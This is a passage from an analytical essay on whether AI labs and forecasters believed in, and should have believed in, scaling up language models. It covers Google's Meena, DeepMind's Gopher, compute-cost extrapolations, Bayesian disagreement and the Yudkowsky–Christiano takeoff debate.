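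Microsoft's later decisions are better evidence of conviction. In March 2021, when it could already try GPT-3, it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, but did not announce the deal. The two companies began negotiating the next investment, of $10 billion, in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. By then Microsoft was acting on Claim 4, but it also wanted proof that people would pay. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told employees they needed to reach $100 million in revenue to justify the next investment.

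### Did Google and DeepMind believe in scaling?

Branwen thought in 2020 that OpenAI believed in the scaling hypothesis and that Google Brain and DeepMind did not. Neither laboratory lacked computers. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had 600. He also noted that Google had recently used a hundred times the usual amount of compute to search automatically for a better network design. This was a large bet on compute, but Google used it to improve the design, whereas someone who accepted Claim 4 would have trained a larger network.

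Google Brain's researchers had also built very large networks. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues published a language model with up to 137 billion parameters, but it used only a small part of them for each word. In October 2019 Google released T5, which had 11 billion parameters and used all of them. T5 was seven times larger than GPT-2, and its developers had concluded from a long series of experiments that size was among the factors that helped most. Training T5 took about a tenth as much compute as GPT-3 would need a few months later.

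The most direct evidence against Branwen's view is Meena, a chatbot that Google described in January 2020. It had 2.6 billion parameters and learned only to predict the next part of a conversation. Daniel Adiwardana and colleagues asked people to judge whether its replies made sense and were specific to what the other speaker had said. The best version passed 79% of the time, compared with 86% for humans. Versions with lower perplexity got better ratings almost without exception, and the researchers suggested that lowering it further might bring human-level conversation within reach.

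That same month, Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would make models more useful, but Google had just shown that it did for conversation. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Shazeer also wrote an internal memo predicting that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. If the report is accurate, at least one senior researcher at Google Brain believed in language models as firmly as anyone at OpenAI.

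Google did not release Meena to the public. Its successor, LaMDA, had 137 billion parameters and took slightly more compute to train than GPT-3. Google demonstrated it in May 2021, but outsiders could not try it until a small trial in 2022. Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had started the Meena project, left in 2021 and founded their own chatbot company. Google had reasons to hold back even a good chatbot, because it had a profitable search engine to protect and a reputation to lose if the chatbot said something offensive. To outsiders in 2021, holding back for these reasons would have looked the same as a lack of interest in scaling.

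DeepMind fits Branwen's description better. It had concentrated on games and ideas from neuroscience, and published no large language model before GPT-3. But it was willing to pay for scale when it trusted the method. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites an estimate of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. That is about half of GPT-3's compute, used on a board game almost three years earlier. DeepMind could have trained a language model nearly as large as GPT-3 if its leaders had expected enough from one.

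DeepMind then moved quickly. In its December 2021 report on Gopher, a language model 60% larger than GPT-3, it said it had trained the model for 920 hours in November and December 2020. That was about six months after the GPT-3 paper appeared and a year before DeepMind made Gopher public. Branwen may have been right about DeepMind's views when he wrote in mid-2020, but they were about to change. By 2022 he thought both laboratories had moved a long way toward scaling.

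Taken literally, his view was too strong for Google Brain, where some researchers clearly believed in scaling. It was more accurate about the people who set the budgets. Before May 2020, neither laboratory had trained a language model close to GPT-3's size that used all its parameters on every word, although both could easily have paid for one.

### How quickly others matched GPT-3

Microsoft caught up faster than Scott had feared. In February 2020, eight months after his email about the trouble with BERT, it announced a language model with 17 billion parameters, 50 times as many as BERT-large. Its engineers learned to train large models within a year of its leaders deciding they wanted them, which suggests that the company had lagged mainly because such models had not been a priority.

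The table lists early models with at least as many parameters as GPT-3. It leaves out models that use only some of their parameters for each token, because they need much less compute for their size.

| Model | Organisation | Parameters | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 billion | April 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | August 2021 |
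| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 |

Huawei released the first of these eleven months after GPT-3, though it apparently trained its largest version on much less text than GPT-3 used. Seven models in two years is a quick response for an industry that has to order processors and build data centres. Because all seven came before ChatGPT, they also count against Branwen's expectation that few organisations would change course after GPT-3.

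Developers built these models for various reasons. Huawei built its model for Chinese and Naver for Korean, languages that made up little of GPT-3's training data. Meta released OPT so that researchers outside the large companies could study a model like GPT-3. A company that feared being left behind would have acted much like one that had come to believe Claim 3. Some developers had probably started planning before May 2020. DeepMind, for example, had to collect text and write software before it started training Gopher in November 2020, and it has not said when it decided to build the model.

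## Whether confidence was justified on the evidence of the time

Few researchers and forecasters expected so much from scaling, but whether they should have is a separate question, since they could have overlooked evidence that made it predictable. Gwern Branwen raised this question in a draft, where he asked which graph he ought to have believed and whether he and others had been "wrong, or just unlucky".

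### What the graphs showed in 2012, 2017 and early 2020

By the end of 2012, nobody had published a scaling curve for large deep networks, and AlexNet gave only a single point. Making a network bigger by adding many layers often made the results worse until 2015, when researchers popularised residual connections, which let a layer pass its input along unchanged. A well-informed person at the end of 2012 could be fairly confident of Claim 1 (gains) for tasks like labelling photographs, but had almost no evidence for Claim 2 (regularity) or Claim 3 (breadth).

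By the end of 2017, a graph published by Hestness and colleagues at Baidu gave some grounds for confidence. Air Street Press' *The State of AI Report*, a later retrospective, dates the first evidence for scaling laws to 2015. Baidu's earlier speech results fit that date, but they covered only one task. In May 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* made a general but cautious claim that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" within many current domains. There was still very little evidence for Claim 3, and next-word prediction had the least encouraging slope of the five tasks in the 2017 paper.

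In early 2020 the trend lines for language models covered six orders of magnitude in model size, GPT-2's scores on several tasks had risen with size, and versions of Google's Meena chatbot with lower loss had conversed better. Branwen's *2019 News*, his review of that year, names scaling as its theme. It says that "scaling is working" and that the evidence increasingly favoured reaching general intelligence with very large networks of simple units. These statements are more confident than his later account of his doubts before GPT-3 suggests, but he often edits old pages, so the wording may be later.

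The probabilities in the table are judgments, and another reader could reasonably change most of them by ten or twenty percentage points. They are more likely to be too high than too low, because anyone estimating them now knows what happened.

| Claim | End of 2012 | End of 2017 | Early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gains) | 80%, given labelled data | 95% | 99% |
| 2 (regularity), for the next hundredfold increase in compute | 30% | 70% | 85% |
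| 3 (breadth) | 3% | 10% | 45% |
| 4 (investment), for ten times more spending | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| 4 (investment), for a thousand times more | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| 5 (sufficiency) | 2% | 5% | 15% |

Claim 4 needs two rows because the lower end of its range was easy to justify early. Ten times the cost of AlexNet would have been a few thousand dollars. Spending a thousand times as much was hardly possible because, according to OpenAI, few groups before 2014 could train one network on more than eight processors.

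### Cheap tests and old disappointments

Supporters of scaling could argue that a laboratory could try a tenfold increase in compute without being confident about a hundredfold one. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters took about a thirteenth of the full model's compute, because OpenAI trained both on the same amount of text. A laboratory could train the smaller model first, check whether its loss still followed the trend from earlier models, and stop there if it did not.

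This is a good argument about loss, but it is weaker for abilities such as arithmetic, where the smaller model's results would have been misleading.

Doubters could point to sixty years of AI researchers promising too much. That record was a good reason to distrust researchers' promises, but it was weak evidence about what a sudden increase in compute would do, because the earlier disappointments came from systems that used whatever computing was ordinary at the time. When OpenAI extended its data back to 1959, it found that the compute used to train learning systems had doubled about every two years until 2012, through booms and AI winters alike, which is roughly what cheaper chips would give.

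Limited data was a better objection. Until about 2018, most of the impressive results in vision and speech needed examples that people had labelled by hand, and labelling a trillion of them was impractical. Learning from raw text removed the need for hand labelling, but it was still unclear whether the internet held enough good text and whether text covered enough of the world.

### The sum that seemed to rule scaling out

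The most quantitative objection was about cost. OpenAI had estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about elevenfold a year. Chips were not getting cheaper nearly that fast, so most of the increase had to come from higher spending.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long this could last. He put the cost of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, at about $10 million, and calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, it would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five or six years. A technology company with $20 billion to spend could keep up for only about four years. He noted that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a committee of the US House of Representatives to expect the trend to continue for five more years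 on existing hardware.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise with Google's rental prices, at about $450 per petaflop/s-day. By the end of 2021 their trend line called for a model that used just over a million petaflop/s-days, which would cost about $450 million. We can extend the line to the end of 2025:

- Four years is 48 months, and 48 / 3.4 is about 14 doublings.
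- Fourteen doublings, with the fraction included, multiply the cost by about 18,000.
- $450 million × 18,000 is about $8 trillion for one training run.

If a dollar bought twice as much computing every four years, the projected cost of training would still be $4 trillion. On Lohn and Musser's figures, the projection passes the yearly cost of the Apollo programme in October 2024 and US GDP in June 2026. Prices falling at that rate would delay the GDP crossing by only five months.

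Some people concluded that either human-level AI would arrive before about 2025 or the field would enter another AI winter. Lohn and Musser instead expected progress to continue, but to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications and less on "brute-force" methods.

They and Carey were right that the trend could not last. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth in training compute for notable models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010, a doubling about every six months. At that rate, compute grows about 280-fold in four years, compared with 18,000-fold under the old trend. Lohn and Musser's trend line had reached about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵, roughly an eightieth of that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs have cost about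 $500 million in computing, rather than $8 trillion. Malik, in *70 Years of AI*, gives a peak of $388 million up to 2025.

The mistaken premise was that scaling needed compute to keep doubling every 3.4 months. GPT-3 had already shown otherwise. It used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had two and a half years earlier, whereas keeping to the trend from AlphaGo Zero would have required nine doublings. AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large experiment that made the trend look steeper than it was. Lohn and Musser's fitted line ran well below AlphaGo Zero, so GPT-3 looked to them only a little below the trend, and they wrote that the doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted". Anyone who compared the two models directly in June 2020 could have seen that scaling was still producing results even though the trend had broken.

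The doubters were right that elevenfold annual growth in raw compute was unaffordable, but better algorithms made up much of the difference. Scott Alexander's figure for annual growth in effective compute, which includes gains from algorithms, is 10.7-fold.

The limit on spending was also higher than it looked. Carey took his $20 billion figure from the research budgets of Amazon and Google in 2017. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that five American companies plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI. That total covers many models and the serving of their users, so it isn't comparable to the cost of one training run, but few people in 2018 would have believed it.

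### One set of data, opposite conclusions

People drew opposite conclusions from OpenAI's compute data. Brockman used the trend to argue that general intelligence might be near. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, replied that one could easily read the data the other way. *On AI and Compute* describes people whom the same figures had led to "the exact opposite view". They reasoned that if getting from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times more compute, progress had been very expensive and the money would run out.

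Carey suggested asking whether general intelligence was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. Someone who thought it was further away should expect it to take more than six years. But he also calculated that, before then, the trend might pass the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. He put that compute at around 7 million petaflop/s-days, but the estimates behind the figure ran from 200 to 70 trillion, a range wide enough to support almost any date.

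People can also disagree when they read the evidence in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna and Ben are considering Claim 3 in January 2020. Anna remembers the expert systems of the 1980s and gives it a 5% chance of being true. Ben has watched neural networks take over speech, vision and Go, and gives it 40%. They read the scaling laws and the GPT-2 results, and agree that this evidence is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each should then multiply their odds by four.

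| | Before | Odds before | Odds after | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 1 to 19 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Ben | 40% | 2 to 3 | 8 to 3 | 73% |

Anna still thinks the claim is probably false and Ben now thinks it is probably true, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Anna would need two more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength to reach 77%, and more loss curves from the same kind of network would not be independent.

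However, Anna and Ben might still agree about what to do. Suppose a model like GPT-3 costs $5 million and would be worth $50 million if Claim 3 is true and nothing otherwise. It is then worth building if the probability of Claim 3 is above 10%, so Anna should pay for it even though she expects it to fail. Their disagreement matters if the next model costs $30 million and has the same potential value, because the threshold is then 60%.

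### "Just extrapolate"

There were several trends, and extending some of them gave absurd answers. This is a problem for the argument, often made by people who call the result obvious, that one only had to extend the trend.

Parameter counts grew about 1,500-fold in the two years between GPT-1 and GPT-3. At that rate, models would have had around four quintillion parameters by December 2024. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, instead extrapolated the slower growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4, taking GPT-4's size as 1.8 trillion, and got close to 10 trillion. He estimated that the leading models in use that month had far fewer, about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are guesses from prices and speeds, and he says the GPT-4o figure could be off by a factor of two, but an error of that size is far too small to explain a gap of about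 ten million times between the GPT-1 to GPT-3 trend and his estimates.

Erdil gives several reasons for the reversal. Chinchilla had already given companies a reason to train smaller models, and after ChatGPT they had another, because they had to serve enormous numbers of users. They also learned to train small models on the output of large ones, and long chains of reasoning steps made fast models more valuable. Training compute kept growing, so a 2021 forecast that extrapolated compute did reasonably well, while one that extrapolated model size did badly, even though the two looked like the same trend at the time.

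BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026) cites an estimate by the analyst firm Omdia that parameter counts at the frontier have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the two years before. Sam Altman noticed the slowdown early. In April 2023, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, he compared the race for parameters to the old race for faster clock speeds, which chip makers had abandoned.

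The better-known failed predictions were about self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous car in commercial service by 2021, and in April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, shut down in 2022, and Tesla did not carry its first robotaxi passengers until June 2025, in a handful of cars. Branwen called self-driving cars "a bitter mystery" in the same review that declared scaling a success. The cars had kept improving, but the promises depended on how rarely a car must fail before it can drive without a person and how long it would take to remove the last rare failures, and nobody had a graph of either. Branwen's 2022 forecast that the disappointment would continue also turned out to be wrong.

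A more modest forecast had done well in the meantime. In 2019 the annual State of AI Report predicted that self-driving would remain largely at the research stage and that no company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. According to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million miles. Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend heavily on how it is graded, however. The same page counts the report's 2020 forecast of a 10-trillion-parameter model within a year as correct because Microsoft demonstrated that its software could train models of up to 32 trillion parameters, although no one was using a model of that size.

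In 2023 the State of AI Report wrongly predicted a training run costing more than $1 billion within a year. State of AI Report (2026) says that the prediction has since come true, and describes its misses in general as errors of "timing, more than direction". The estimates of $388 million and $500 million don't support the first remark, unless the cost of a run includes more than computing. Timing also matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to invest, because Claim 4 says that the money is worth spending now.

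### Did GPT-3 continue a trend or break one?

Even when a trend holds, people can disagree about whether it predicted anything important. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had this disagreement in an online debate in late 2021. Christiano, who had led early work at OpenAI on training models from human ratings, expects AI to improve fairly smoothly and forecasts by extending trends. The debate stalled over what to measure. "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Yudkowsky asked. Christiano offered several answers, including the compute needed to do a fixed task, the revenue from a fixed investment and, for board games, players' ratings.

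In the discussion that followed, one commenter posted a graph of scores on Penn Treebank, an old test of next-word prediction. GPT-3 was a year or two ahead of the trend, which the commenter did not find very impressive. Branwen, exasperated, replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its Penn Treebank score, and that using this score was a precise answer to the wrong question. He listed things people wanted to know: at what loss a model could break into other computers, at what size it would start to learn from examples in its prompt, and how much customers would pay for the next small improvement. The commenter could not answer these questions from the graph, and could only predict that the line would keep going down.

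Christiano thought this was a caricature, because researchers also plot performance on the tasks they care about. He thought the interesting thing about GPT-3 was that the trends had continued when pessimists, on weak arguments, had expected them to break. Branwen agreed that the trends had continued and that this had shocked people who dismissed simple scaling, but he denied that anyone could have used the trends to predict what the model would be able to do.

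Each view is right about a different measure. GPT-3's loss continued an existing trend, but its accuracy on three-digit addition jumped between neighbouring model sizes, which nobody had forecast. Many other tasks fell between these two patterns, so anyone judging usefulness has to specify the task.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. A historian who has found the right scale can later draw a smooth curve through both years, but the people living through them didn't have that scale, and choosing it is the hard part of the forecast.

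Yudkowsky complained that it's easy to be unsurprised in retrospect, and he wanted Christiano to name milestones in advance. They found one, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. At those odds, this single result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two. Christiano had also warned that his method suited theorem proving poorly, because so little money had gone into it that there was hardly a trend to extend.
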